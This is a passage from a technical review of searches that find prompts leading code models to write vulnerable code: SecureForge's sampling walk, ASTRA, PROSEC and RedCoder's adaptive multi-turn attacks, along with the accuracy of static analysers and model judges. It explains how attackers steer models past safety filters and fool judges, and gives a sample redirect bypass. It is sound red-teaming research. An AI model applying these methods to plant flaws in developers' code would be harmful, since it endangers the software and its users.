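SecureForge makes two assumptions to simplify this. It treats every fluent prompt as equally likely, so u(x′) and u(x) cancel, and it treats rephrasing as symmetric, so the two g terms cancel. That leaves

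α = min( 1, p(x′) / p(x) ).

Suppose the current prompt fails 50% of the time and the rewrite fails 30% of the time. The program accepts the rewrite with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If it rejects the rewrite, it keeps the current prompt and requests another rewrite. If the current prompt failed 30% of the time and the rewrite 50%, the program would always accept the rewrite.

```text
start at a seed x that has already failed
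repeat for a fixed number of steps:
    ask the trusted model to rewrite x as x'
    sample programs for x' and check them with Semgrep
    estimate p(x') from the share of programs flagged
    draw a random number r between 0 and 1
    if r < p(x') / p(x):
        continue from x'
    otherwise:
        stay at x
```

An example with only two prompts shows why the rule works. Suppose prompt A fails half the time, prompt B fails 30% of the time, and the trusted model always turns one into the other. The walk moves to B on 60% of its steps at A and moves to A on every step at B. In the long run, it spends five eighths of its steps at A and three eighths at B, which matches the ratio of their failure rates, 0.5 to 0.3. At those shares, moves from A to B (5/8 × 0.6) balance moves from B to A (3/8 × 1).

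The walk accepts some rewrites that fail less often than the current prompt, so it can pass through safer prompts to reach other groups of failing ones. If it accepted only rewrites that failed more often, it would soon run out of improvements and produce many versions of a few prompts that fail very often.

The rewriting instruction also encourages variety by asking for a task that needs the same libraries and skills but is more than the old task with the names changed. For example, a request to look up a user could become one to search a shop's past orders. Because the libraries are supposed to stay the same, the walk is unlikely to reach a flaw that appears only with a different library, unless another seed uses that library.

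The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory's method also runs a second walk from each seed to look for nearby prompts that produce safe code. By comparing the two sets of prompts, a tester can see which details of a request separate safe answers from vulnerable ones.

### How many programs to sample for each prompt

The acceptance rule requires an estimate of p(x) for both prompts. SecureForge samples programs from each prompt until its estimate is precise enough, whereas CodeLMSec sampled a fixed number per prompt. SecureForge measures precision with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability.

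Before any sampling, suppose every value of p(x) between 0 and 1 is equally plausible (a "uniform prior"). If Semgrep flags s programs out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), with

mean = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

variance = (s + 1)(n − s + 1) / [ (n + 2)² (n + 3) ].

SecureForge stops sampling a prompt when the variance falls below 0.015, so it takes more samples from prompts whose answers vary. If half the programs fail, it needs 14 samples, which give a variance of 0.0147. If all or none of them fail, it needs only six, because the variance is 0.0153 after five and 0.0122 after six. An example in the toolkit's documentation stops after only four or five samples, so the software may use a different prior, or the example may be just an illustration.

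The estimate is still rough. A variance of 0.015 is a standard deviation of about 0.12, which is large compared with the difference between 0.5 and 0.3. In the worked step, the program could easily estimate 0.62 for the current prompt and 0.18 for the rewrite, which would cut the chance of accepting the rewrite from 0.6 to 0.29. If the errors went the other way, the estimates could be 0.38 and 0.42, and the program would be certain to accept the rewrite. The safer prompt would appear more dangerous than the other roughly one time in eight.

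*The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations* (2009) analyses two versions of such a walk that use estimates in place of exact values. One makes new estimates for the current and proposed candidates at every step, and in general it samples only approximately from the target. The other keeps the current candidate's estimate until the walk moves. If the estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average, this version still samples from the exact target in the long run. *A practical guide to pseudo-marginal methods for computational inference in systems biology* (2019) notes that such methods have therefore been called "exact approximations".

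SecureForge's output files record one pair of counts for each prompt, which suggests that it keeps old estimates. These estimates are probably biased. The mean of the Beta distribution is pulled towards one half, and even the plain share s/n becomes slightly biased when the results determine when sampling stops. The choice between the Beta mean and the plain share matters most when a prompt always or never fails. If the current prompt failed in all six tries and the rewrite failed in none, the program would never accept the rewrite using the plain shares, but would accept it one time in seven using the Beta means, which are 7/8 and 1/8.

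Keeping old estimates also lets prompts with lucky scores stay in the walk longer than they should. If a prompt's true failure rate is 0.3 but it scored 0.5 by chance, the program would reject 40% of rewrites correctly estimated at 0.3. Lucky scores will tend to drop when someone retests the prompts.

More sampling would make the estimates more precise, but halving the standard deviation for a prompt that fails half the time would take about 64 programs instead of 14. For collecting failing prompts, the rough estimates are probably a sensible trade-off, since a misjudged step only moves the walk to a less useful prompt. They are less suitable for ranking individual prompts by risk.

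### When the simplifying assumptions fail

Developers write some fluent prompts more often than others. For example, many more developers need a user lookup than a parser for an obscure file format. The simplified rule ignores this difference because it samples in proportion to p(x) alone, so a rare request can take up as much of the walk as a common one.

It can also drift towards requests that hardly anyone would make. An example of a failing prompt in the toolkit's documentation requests a web app that puts user input directly into SQL query strings, which is practically a request for the vulnerability. It may be only an illustration, but nothing in the rewriting instruction prevents such a prompt, and the acceptance rule favours it because it fails nearly every time. Running the first stage's filter again on every rewrite would be a simple precaution.

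Many real prompts are poorly written. Li (2025) found that vulnerability rates rose as harmless requests became less clear, complete or consistent. GPT-5.4 writes tidy requests, so a walk that relies on it will probably miss many poorly written prompts that lead to vulnerable code.

A typing error in a prompt can be enough to make a model write vulnerable code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* tested three open models on CWEval tasks, replacing one character, three characters or a whole token at a time. One task asked for a function to unpack an archive. Changing the comma after "otherwise" to a "V" in its description made DeepSeek-Coder leave out the check that keeps unpacked files inside the chosen folder. The main experiment used temperature zero, where a small shift in the model's probabilities can switch the output from secure to vulnerable. With random sampling,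 p(x) might change much less. Still, the result shows that a walk over well-written prompts can miss a failure that a one-character change would expose.

Rephrasing is probably not symmetric either, because a language model produces some wordings more often than others. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had models paraphrase human-written texts 15 times in a row. The paraphrases settled into a small set of recurring versions across several models and text lengths, and changing the settings or alternating between models disrupted this pattern only slightly. SecureForge prompts for a different task at each step, which may keep the prompts more varied than paraphrasing would, but they still depend on what one model tends to write.

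The two-prompt example shows how much this can distort the sample. Suppose the trusted model turns A into B four times as often as it turns B into A. The full rule would correct for this by lowering the acceptance probability from 0.6 to 0.15. SecureForge's rule keeps it at 0.6, so the walk spends 2.4 times as long at B as at A, when it should spend only 0.6 times as long. The sample therefore reflects the trusted model's rewriting tendencies as well as the tested model's weaknesses. A tester could estimate the missing terms by using an open model for the rewriting, because the probability of each rewrite could then be computed in both directions.

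The walk is also too short to explore much of the space of possible prompts. The toolkit's example records 16 steps, and a longer run uses 32. A walk that short stays close to its seed, so the final collection would depend heavily on the 250 starting points even if both assumptions held.

The failing prompts are still valid, because the search tests each one. However, their frequency in the search does not measure how often real users encounter failures.

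### Comparison with plain rephrasing

To test whether the acceptance rule helped, the team compared the walk with a procedure that kept rephrasing the original seed. In the best case, the walk was twice as successful at finding new failing prompts, but the typical gain was smaller.

The comparison supports using feedback, but it does not show that Metropolis-Hastings is the best way to use it. Unlike plain rephrasing, the walk rejects some rewrites and moves away from the seed, and either difference could help. A tester who cares only about the number of failures might do as well by always continuing from the worst prompt found so far.

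Feedback helps only if prompts similar to a failing one tend to fail too. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. It used CodeQL to measure how far vulnerabilities persisted across a request and four rewrites with the same meaning. The scores for the five wordings ranged from 24% to 50% for GPT-5.2 and from 24% to 83% for Gemini-3 Flash. Weaknesses therefore often survive rewording, but not reliably. This comparison covers only rewording, whereas SecureForge also changes the task.

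The Stanford team tested ten models: CodeLlama 7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen3 30B, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, and three sizes of GPT-5.4. They then used the failing prompts to tune system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) so that the models would write safer code.

All the tests were in Python, which rules out many of the memory errors found in C. Each test consisted of one request and one answer, whereas developers who work with coding agents usually take several turns, in a project that already contains code. Because the walk depends on Semgrep's results, a false alarm would steer it as readily as a real flaw.

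### The size of the collection and the cost

*Custom Prompts for Safer Code* reports expanding the 250 seeds into 80,000 requests. However, with 32 steps from each seed, the walk would propose only 250 × 32 = 8,000 rewrites. Reaching 80,000 would take 320 steps per seed. Including the second walk, towards safe code, would bring the total to only 16,000.

The figure of 80,000 has two plausible explanations. It may be the total number of proposed rewrites, if the team ran separate walks for each of the ten models and proposed 8,000 rewrites per model. Or it may count programs, since 8,000 prompts with six to 14 programs each would give between 48,000 and 112,000 programs. Either way, 8,000 is the more credible number of prompts for one model, and the walk would have accepted fewer distinct prompts than that.

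The reported token use fits this lower number. The team says SecureForge needs about 50 million tokens to produce a tuned system prompt. At six or more programs each, 80,000 prompts would require at least 480,000 programs, which leaves only about 100 tokens per program and none for rewriting or for writing tests. With 8,000 prompts, the total is realistic.

The team puts the cost at about $150, at a price of $15 per million tokens. But 50 million tokens at that price would cost $750. For $150, the team could buy 10 million tokens, or 50 million at $3 per million. Even $750 is modest for a company that depends on a coding model, although a team repeating the search for every new model version would pay it each time.

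### Other searches that use feedback

Few other published searches from 2025 and 2026 use results this way to find ordinary requests that lead to insecure code. *ASTRA* (2025), a Purdue University system that adapts its tests as it runs, is the closest. *RedCoder* (2025) adapts to a model's replies during a conversation, but its seed instructions ask directly for vulnerable code.

Some general testing systems use tree search, which keeps a record of every branch it has tried. *Prism* (2025) applies it to ordinary programming tasks, though without testing security. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses it to look for language-model failures of all kinds. At each step, ProbeLLM chooses between exploring widely and testing close variants of a known failure. It then selects a branch by a rule that favours both high failure rates and branches with few tests so far. A common form of this rule gives each branch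 the score

failure rate + c · √( ln N / n ),

where N is the total number of tests, n is the number on that branch, and c controls how much the search explores. With c = 1, a branch with five failures in ten tests scores 1.01, and another with one failure in four scores 1.06. The search would try the second branch next, because four tests say little about it.

A tree search can return to a promising prompt it left long ago, whereas the SecureForge walk compares only the current prompt and its latest rewrite. Tree search could therefore suit a tester with a small budget who wants many different failures. The walk has the advantage of a defined target distribution, at least when its assumptions hold.

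*SecProbe* (2026) uses earlier results to choose the difficulty of the next task. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. When the existing tasks do not suit the model under test, several AI agents create a new task. SecProbe's 353 tasks cover six programming languages and 151 types of weakness, and it needed fewer tasks to reach a given level of assessment. But it tests whether coding agents can find and repair vulnerabilities, which is a different skill from avoiding them in new code. Its selection method could be adapted to ordinary requests by treating a secure program as a right answer.

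## Searching by task type, weakness and conversation

A SecureForge walk takes small steps and rarely gets far from its seed. *ASTRA*, from Purdue University, tries to search more widely by first sorting programming requests into categories. It then tests requests from different categories and concentrates on those that lead the model to write vulnerable code. Each result also updates the estimated risk of similar requests, including ones that have not been sent.

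The team built ASTRA for a contest that allowed few tests. In this contest, described in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), five university teams built automatic attackers while five others hardened an 8-billion-parameter coding model. An attacker had 200 scored conversations with each defender, each up to five prompts long. After the first tournament, it also had 200 unscored conversations with each defender to look for weaknesses. The attackers could not see the model's weights. CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser, checked the defenders' Python code. Attackers could also score by getting help with a cyberattack, a separate task that human experts judged.

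### Sorting requests into dimensions and classes

The Purdue team divided secure code generation into six dimensions and describes four of them:

| Dimension | What varies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness type | The flaw that the code could contain | SQL injection, integer overflow |
| Coding context | The kind of program and who uses it | Web server, command-line tool |
| Language feature | How data and decisions pass through the code | Global variables, two names for the same data |
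| Task type | What the developer wants done | Writing, completing or refactoring code |

To make a prompt, the program picks one option from each dimension, and a language model writes a request that fits them all. Six dimensions with 20 options each would give 64 million combinations, far too many to test.

The team chose dimensions that seemed likely to affect security. A command-line tool may reasonably trust input from the person running it, but a web server receives input from strangers. A model that writes secure code from a description may overlook an existing flaw when it refactors (reorganises) somebody else's code. Some language features also make untrusted data harder to follow. For example, a program might check whether a web address is safe and then visit it even if the check fails.

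The options in each dimension form a tree, with broad classes at the top. For weaknesses, the top level has four classes:

- Flow bugs let untrusted data reach a sensitive operation without a proper check, as in SQL injection.
- Typestate bugs use something in the wrong order or state, such as opening a file and never closing it.
- Numeric bugs include integer overflow.
- Functional bugs are mistakes in using a particular library or service, such as reading only the first page of results from cloud storage.

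The cloud storage mistake would give incomplete results rather than let an attacker in, but CodeGuru has a rule for it. ASTRA's counts can therefore include bugs that many people would not call vulnerabilities.

The team defined the upper levels by hand because language models produced too many classes or too few, and sometimes missed important ones. The lowest level was too large for that, so a language model filled it in. Asking directly for a long list produced many repeats, so the team first asked for different aspects of a subject and then for a list for each aspect. In a test on safety problems with an email assistant, this increased the number of distinct problems a small model listed from about 30 to about 260.

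### Starting with borderline cases

In the first stage, which does not involve the model under test, the program samples 3,000 prompts evenly from the categories. A panel of static analysers and language models assesses each prompt, and the share of the panel that finds a safety violation becomes the prompt's initial risk estimate. The program combines these estimates for each class in the tree and samples more prompts from the riskier classes. It still chooses a fixed share at random so that early results do not rule out a class. *About ASTRA*, the project page of Purdue's PurCL group, says this stage produces millions of prompts.

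A tester who can send only a few hundred queries has to choose which ones to send. ASTRA starts with borderline cases, where the panel disagrees. In one example, a web program receives a name from a visitor, copies it into a variable called `trusted_name`, and needs code to look that person up in a database. CodeGuru flags the resulting code because nothing has checked the name. Some language models classify it as safe, apparently because the variable name contains the word "trusted".

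Such prompts are promising because the model under test may well make the same mistake as several other capable models. But the panel can also disagree because CodeGuru has wrongly flagged safe code. Selecting for disagreement therefore tends to select CodeGuru's mistakes as well as the models'. This matters particularly here because CodeGuru's results also determined which code counted as vulnerable in the contest.

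### How one answer changes the next request

In the second stage, ASTRA sends borderline prompts to the model under test and adjusts the risk estimates to fit that model. Every class in the tree has one counter for vulnerable answers and another for safe ones. To choose the next prompt, ASTRA draws a random number for each top-level class from a beta distribution based on its counters. It picks the class with the highest number, then repeats the draw among that class's subclasses until it reaches a specific option. It does this separately for each dimension.

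An invented example with three classes and ten queries shows how this works. Let s be the number of vulnerable answers in a class and f the number of safe ones. Suppose the program knows nothing at the start and draws from the same kind of Beta distribution as in the SecureForge calculation, here Beta(s + 1, f + 1), with its mean as the estimated risk. Every class then begins at 0.50. (The real system would start with the estimates from the first stage.)

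| Query | Draw: flow | Draw: typestate | Draw: numeric | Class tested | Answer | New estimate for that class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.35 | Typestate | Safe | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.51 | Flow | Vulnerable | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.83 | Numeric | Safe | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.22 | Flow | Vulnerable | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.37 | Flow | Safe | 0.60 |
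| 6 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.16 | Typestate | Vulnerable | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.29 | Flow | Vulnerable | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.08 | Flow | Vulnerable | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.33 | Flow | Safe | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.24 | Flow | Vulnerable | 0.67 |

The program spent seven of its ten queries on flow bugs and found five of its six vulnerable answers there. Numeric bugs still have about a 10% chance of being tested next, even after one safe answer. Given the same answers, a rule that always chose the class with the highest estimate would have tested only flow bugs from the second query onwards, and never numeric bugs.

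Suppose query 2 was a request for a database lookup and the answer contained an SQL injection vulnerability. The estimate for all flow bugs rises from 0.50 to 0.67, so the program becomes more likely to test for cross-site scripting, even though it has not yet tried any prompts of that kind. A safe answer makes the program less likely to try related requests.

This saves queries only if a model's weaknesses follow the classes, which they do imperfectly. Code injection, command injection and cross-site scripting all involve untrusted text reaching a place where it can do harm, but PurCL reports success rates of 82%, 63% and 55% respectively for Claude 4 Sonnet. The class is a useful first guess, but the program still needs to test the individual weaknesses.

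The search is also limited because it chooses each dimension separately. Suppose a model handles command injection correctly in web servers but not in command-line tools. The counters for command injection and for command-line tools would both rise, but neither would show that the combination was the problem. The team says it drew on Gibbs sampling, which chooses each variable based on the current values of the others, but its published algorithm leaves this step out.

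Such combinations seem to matter. In tests on four small code models, removing the coding context dimension lowered ASTRA's success rate by between 9 and 24 percentage points, while removing weakness type or language feature lowered it by at most seven points. ASTRA's team suspects that models learn to avoid a weakness in some kinds of program but not others. A search could exploit this by keeping counters for pairs of options, though it would need more queries to fill them.

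### ASTRA's results for secure code generation

The Purdue team reports an overall success rate above 50% against the contest's hardened models, but the rate depends heavily on the defence. In a separate test, the team trained a model to reason through written safety rules before answering. Against this model, ASTRA succeeded 13% of the time for completing code, 16% for refactoring and 17% for writing new code. The model refused 2% of the risky requests, so it mostly wrote code that passed.

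The same test supports treating task type as a search dimension. Against a model protected by a filter, ASTRA succeeded in 44% of refactoring tasks but only 15% of completion and new-code tasks. The team thinks the filter performed worse on refactoring because the user supplied the code, which may have looked unlike the filter's training data.

In the second tournament, the team used a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of tries among options whose success rates are unknown. The options were categories of prompts chosen by rules of thumb. For the third tournament, the team replaced the bandit algorithm with ASTRA and did better against the two strongest defenders, but success against another fell by about 20%. They attributed most of this drop to errors by the model that judged answers during the search. The defenders had also changed, and Sahai and colleagues believe the defenders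 had trained on earlier attacks, so the two tournaments are not a controlled comparison.

The team compared the methods more cleanly in a simulation, running each one 1,000 times on 30 types of prompt with success rates taken from the tournament data. ASTRA found vulnerabilities more efficiently with 100 to 300 conversations. With more conversations, both methods found the riskiest types and had similar success rates. ASTRA's selection rule is itself a form of Thompson sampling, a well-known bandit method, so its advantage probably comes from sharing results between related prompts.

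The judge is a weak point. Running CodeGuru and large language models on every answer would have been expensive, so the team trained a small model to imitate CodeGuru's verdicts. When this judge flagged code as vulnerable, it was right 90% of the time for the filtered model but only 20% of the time for the model that reasoned about safety rules. Against the second model, four out of five apparent successes would push the search towards requests that the model had handled safely.

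The abstract's claim that ASTRA finds 11 to 66% more issues than "existing techniques" is hard to interpret because the team never names the techniques or explains how it calculated the figures. The closest comparisons in the paper are with the team's own bandit system and with versions of ASTRA that lack one component. The abstract of *ASTRA* for the 2025 NeurIPS conference repeats the claim without naming the techniques, and also reports that the system won the attackers' side of the contest.

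That abstract also gives an average success rate of 70.46% for secure code generation across nine models. PurCL's figures for the individual models average 63.43% on that task and 70.46% on the cyberattack task, so the abstract appears to have swapped the two averages. The secure code generation rates range from 48.29% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 78.29% for a small Mistral model, with GPT-5 at 56.27% and Claude 4 Sonnet at 65.46%. PurCL ran these tests with a sample of prompts from the first stage, so the rates measure how well the prepared prompts work, not how well ASTRA adapts to a model. The rates also count some mild faults, such as using APIs that are not recommended, for which GPT-5's rate was 87.5%, compared with 48.7% for command injection.

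### Adding weaknesses to ordinary instructions

Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), mostly from the same Purdue group, used a simpler structure in *PROSEC* to produce requests in bulk. They wanted examples for training models to write secure code. Real examples are scarce, and an earlier project, SafeCoder, obtained only 465 from 145 million code changes. Ordinary programming instructions were also a poor source, since only about 0.7% of those in a standard training set led to code with a known weakness.

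Their method starts with a programming language and a CWE:

```text
for each pair of language and CWE:
    have a language model list situations where the CWE could arise
    select ordinary instructions suited to the language
    for each ordinary instruction:
        have the model combine it with one of the situations
    group the new instructions by similarity
    keep the most central instruction from each group
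```

For example, an ordinary instruction might ask for a function that sorts customer names, and cross-site scripting could arise in a web page that displays text from visitors. Combining the two could produce a request for a page that collects names through a form and displays them in alphabetical order. The page needs to make the names safe before displaying them, but the request doesn't have to include that requirement.

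The ordinary instruction provides variety, because a model that receives only the same CWE description repeatedly tends to produce the same few situations. Xu and colleagues still found too much repetition, so they sampled several answers at a high temperature and added the grouping step. They generated 10,000 instructions for each CWE and kept 2,000, at a cost of about $5 per CWE. The average similarity between instructions fell after the grouping.

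The combined instructions led to 25 times as much vulnerable code as the ordinary ones. If that figure compares equal numbers of instructions, roughly one in six combined instructions would produce a flagged program. That is a large gain for a method that, like CodeLMSec, writes its requests without feedback. A tester could also use the instructions as seeds for a search that uses feedback.

Keeping only the central instruction from each group removes near-copies, but it also removes unusual requests, some of which a model may handle badly. Varied requests also don't guarantee varied flaws, since 2,000 different tasks could all trigger the same static analysis rule.

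The Amazon contest penalised repetition by multiplying each attacker's success rate by a diversity score, which was higher when its successful conversations shared less wording. In the third tournament, one attacker succeeded in 19% of its conversations with a particular defender, but its diversity score of 60% reduced its result to 11%. An attacker could raise this score by rewording a prompt that had already worked. Sahai and colleagues accepted this because models can react differently to paraphrases, but it makes the score a poor measure of how many distinct weaknesses an attacker found. ProSec sets a separate quota for each language and CWE, which at least guarantees a spread of targets.

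### Adapting a conversation to the model's replies

Developers often ask for code, read it, and ask for changes. *RedCoder*, which researchers at the University of California, Davis and the University of Southern California also developed for the Amazon contest, searches for vulnerabilities by holding this kind of conversation with the model. It chooses each message based on the model's previous replies.

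The team first had GPT-4o play an attacker against a smaller model with a safety filter. CodeGuru checked the code at the end of each conversation, and the attacker used the result to plan its next attempt. The team ran 20 rounds for each task and collected 2,098 successful conversations. Whenever a success followed a failure on the same task, another language model compared the two and wrote a short note on what had changed.

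The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the successful conversations. At each turn, RedCoder compares the latest exchange with those in its collection, retrieves the note attached to the most similar one, and uses that note and the conversation so far to write its next message. It can change its approach when the model under test declines, or build on what that model has just written. Retrieving a new note at every turn worked better than keeping one note throughout, and notes that compared a failure with a success worked better than notes based on successes alone.

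The team tested RedCoder on 170 tasks covering 43 types of weakness. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which CodeGuru flagged at least one piece of code:

| Method | CodeLlama-7B | CodeGemma-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 9.40 | 23.52 | 14.70 | 9.40 |
| GCG | 2.35 | 1.76 | 33.14 | 22.49 |
| AutoDAN | 1.76 | 0.59 | 1.76 | 2.94 |
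| CoA-Feedback | 3.90 | 0.61 | 5.56 | 0.66 |
| ActorAttack | 1.76 | 12.35 | 8.24 | 8.82 |
| RedCoder | 39.41 | 61.18 | 65.29 | 40.00 |

GCG and AutoDAN alter a single prompt, while CoA-Feedback and ActorAttack use several turns. In most cases, these four methods did worse than making the request directly. They are weak baselines for this task because they were designed to make models comply with harmful requests in general, and a model can comply and still write code with no vulnerability.

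The direct request is a better baseline, but it apparently gave the model only one chance to write flawed code, whereas a RedCoder conversation gave it up to five. Repeating the direct request five times could have raised its success rate to as much as 39% for CodeLlama and DeepSeek, 55% for Qwen and 74% for CodeGemma. The real rates would be lower, because these figures are calculated as if every task were equally risky, and some tasks lead to flawed code far more often than others. Only RedCoder's result for Qwen is clearly too high for repetition to explain. The team would need to test repeated direct requests to show how much the steering adds.

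The team's tests of safety filters provide better evidence that the conversation matters. A filter that checked each exchange separately made almost no difference. One that checked the whole conversation reduced the rate from 61.18% to 25% for CodeGemma, but only from 65.29% to 54.69% for Qwen. The first filter evidently classed individual messages as harmless even when the conversation as a whole was leading towards insecure code.

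### Ordinary and adversarial prompts

RedCoder's rates do not estimate how often a developer will receive vulnerable code, because even the direct requests in the table were not ordinary ones. The 170 tasks combined the seed requests for vulnerable code with versions that GPT-4o had reworded to sound more natural, and some of the reworded versions still specified that the program should use a visitor's text without checking it.

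An ordinary prompt is one that a developer who wants secure code could plausibly write. If the model responds with vulnerable code, the flaw could end up in real software without anyone intending it, so these failures are evidence about everyday risk. An adversarial prompt deliberately steers the model towards a flaw, and the success rate of such prompts measures how well the model resists someone trying to make it fail.

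Resistance matters most when the attacker and the developer are different people, because an outsider who can alter what the assistant reads could plant a flaw in the developer's program. INSEC, an attack on code completion tools, does this by adding text to a developer's prompt that makes insecure suggestions more likely. A developer who prompts an assistant to write insecure code gains little, since they could have written it themselves.

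A model may be right to refuse an attacker, but it should give a developer who needs a database lookup a secure one. The contest organisers discouraged excessive refusals by multiplying each defender's score by the fourth power of its usefulness on harmless tasks. One defender in the first tournament resisted 87.1% of attacks, but its usefulness score of 74.66% cut its overall score to 27.06%.

Defenders got better at refusing as the contest went on. Between the first and third tournaments, the number of conversations in which they helped with a cyberattack fell from 587 to 178, while the number in which they wrote vulnerable code rose slightly, from 967 to 1,039. Attackers were concentrating more on vulnerable code by then, so the rise does not show that the models became worse at writing secure code. But the figures fit the organisers' view that writing secure code is harder for a model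 than recognising a malicious request.

The Purdue team says that ASTRA uses "realistic" prompts, but the term covers more than ordinary requests. A prompt is realistic if it falls within the assistant's intended work, so a request for a short story is unrealistic for a coding assistant. This rule excludes many strange attacks, but it doesn't depend on the user's intent, and ASTRA's cyberattack prompts also satisfy it.

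ASTRA's coding prompts are harder to classify. In ordinary work, a developer could easily inherit code with a misleading variable name or a safety check that does nothing, then ask an assistant to extend it. But the team chose these features because they confuse models, and the search then favours the combinations that confuse a particular model most. The resulting failures could happen in everyday use, but ASTRA's success rate doesn't measure how often they do.

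ProSec's requests are closer to ordinary work because each begins with a normal instruction. However, the situation added to that instruction could still steer the model toward insecure code, for instance by specifying an unsafe way to do the job. A tester would need a filter like SecureForge's before using these requests to study everyday risk.

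## Deciding whether the generated code is vulnerable

CodeLMSec, SecureForge, ASTRA and RedCoder all search for code that a static analyser flags, so their results depend heavily on the analyser. In 2026, two teams compared static analysers with human reviewers, security tests and working attacks. The analysers often missed flaws in model-written code and flagged a lot of safe code.

### Rule-based static analysis

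A static analyser reads source code and returns a list of alerts, each with a line number, the rule that matched and usually a CWE number. SecureForge, from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, counts a file as vulnerable if it triggers any rule in Semgrep's community set for Python, even one unrelated to the weakness the prompt targeted.

CodeQL's data tracing catches the flaw in the web page function that ChatGPT wrote for *CodeLMSec Benchmark*, which comes down to three steps:

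```python
name = request.args.get('name')
page = template.replace('{{ name }}', name)
return make_response(page, 200)
```

CodeQL recognises the first line as input from a visitor and the last as output to a browser. It finds nothing in between that makes the input safe, so it reports cross-site scripting.

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, describe a flaw that static tools missed. The program redirects visitors to another page, but only after checking that the address belongs to an approved site. A simplified check with the same kind of flaw would be:

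```python
target = request.args.get('next')
host = target.split('/')[2]
if host.startswith('example.com'):
    return redirect(target)
```

An attacker can bypass this check with the host `example.com@evil.com`, because a browser treats the part before the @ as a username and opens the attacker's site. To find the flaw, a detector has to determine which addresses the check accepts, not just whether a check exists.

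Other flaws have no pattern that a rule can match. A function that deletes an invoice without checking who owns it can look just like one that has no need to check. The rule sets also have gaps. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) used GPT-4o alongside CodeQL because CodeQL covers only some of the 25 weaknesses in the study. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL could analyse only the C and C++ files that compiled.

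### Why fragments are hard to judge

Whether a short piece of code is vulnerable can depend on the program around it. For example, a function `read_report(path)` that opens any file path it receives has a path traversal flaw if a website passes it a name typed by a visitor, but is harmless if its only caller passes a fixed name. A data-flow query needs a place where untrusted text enters, so it will usually report nothing if the fragment doesn't include one. A simple pattern rule might flag the function whether the name is typed by a visitor or fixed.

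Whether an alert points to a real vulnerability can also depend on how the program will run. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) used BaxBench, a set of tasks for writing the server side of web applications. Each server must listen on the address 0.0.0.0 so that the tests can reach it from outside its container. Semgrep flags this setting because it can expose a program to the whole network. The alert would be sensible for a program on a developer's laptop, but here the specification requires the setting.

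### Measured error rates

Firouzi and Ghafari's team checked 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, each aimed at one weakness. Their reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep passed almost the same share, 60%, but it passed many vulnerable programs and flagged many secure ones. CodeQL passed 80% and missed two thirds of the vulnerable programs.

Lunghi and colleagues compared alerts from Semgrep and Bandit, another Python analyser, with an independent check on three sets of tasks. They tested DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two Qwen2.5 models and counted only programs that worked.

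| Programs | Analyser | Compared with | Vulnerable programs flagged | Flagged programs that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | Human labels | 34% | 67% |
| Same programs | Semgrep | Human labels | 54% | 52% |
| Same programs | Both agree | Human labels | 30% | 76% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, SecEvalPlus | Semgrep or Bandit | Security tests | 4–6% | 75–83% |
| Same study, BaxBench | Semgrep or Bandit | Exploits | 32–42% | 39–68% |
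| Same study, RiskyPy | Semgrep or Bandit | Model judge | 80–94% | 48–61% |

The BaxBench row leaves out one model that produced only 12 working programs.

The figures in the last column should be compared with the share of all working programs that are vulnerable. On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of working programs failed a security test, so a tool that flagged programs at random would have been right about as often. On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against 38.6% of DeepSeek's flagged applications and 41.0% of all its working applications, so an alert did not help predict whether an attack would work.

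These results look much worse than the CodeLMSec team's own check, in which reviewers agreed with CodeQL on 135 of 140 flagged programs. The gap may arise partly because many CodeLMSec prompts involve a web request, which gives CodeQL a starting point for tracing data through the program. Reviewers who see an alert first may also be inclined to accept it. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers labelled each program for only one weakness, so their figures do not show whether the tools' alerts about other weaknesses were correct.

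### Language models as judges

A language-model judge receives the code, often with a description of the task, and returns a verdict and an explanation. It doesn't need a separate rule for each flaw, and it can consider what the task requires. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), a model judge's verdicts on 100 Python snippets were much closer to human labels than Bandit's were. However, the snippets came from a test of a deliberate attack, and planted flaws may be easier to recognise than accidental ones.

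A model's verdict can depend on how someone asks the question. GPT-4o often presented the flawed redirect program as secure, but found the problem once Firouzi and Ghafari mentioned the risk of open redirects. Superficial cues also affect the verdict, such as the variable name `trusted_name` in ASTRA's borderline cases.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined judgements of whether code worked, not whether it was secure, but the mistakes are probably similar. In 37% of the faulty functions that judges approved, the judge had overlooked wrong behaviour, such as a missing check that the description had asked for. Judges also rejected correct code because they misread a statement or could not see a definition elsewhere in the program. They were more likely to overrate code written by models than code written by people. If the same bias applies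 to security, a model judge will be too lenient with the model-written code that these studies test.

### Running an exploit

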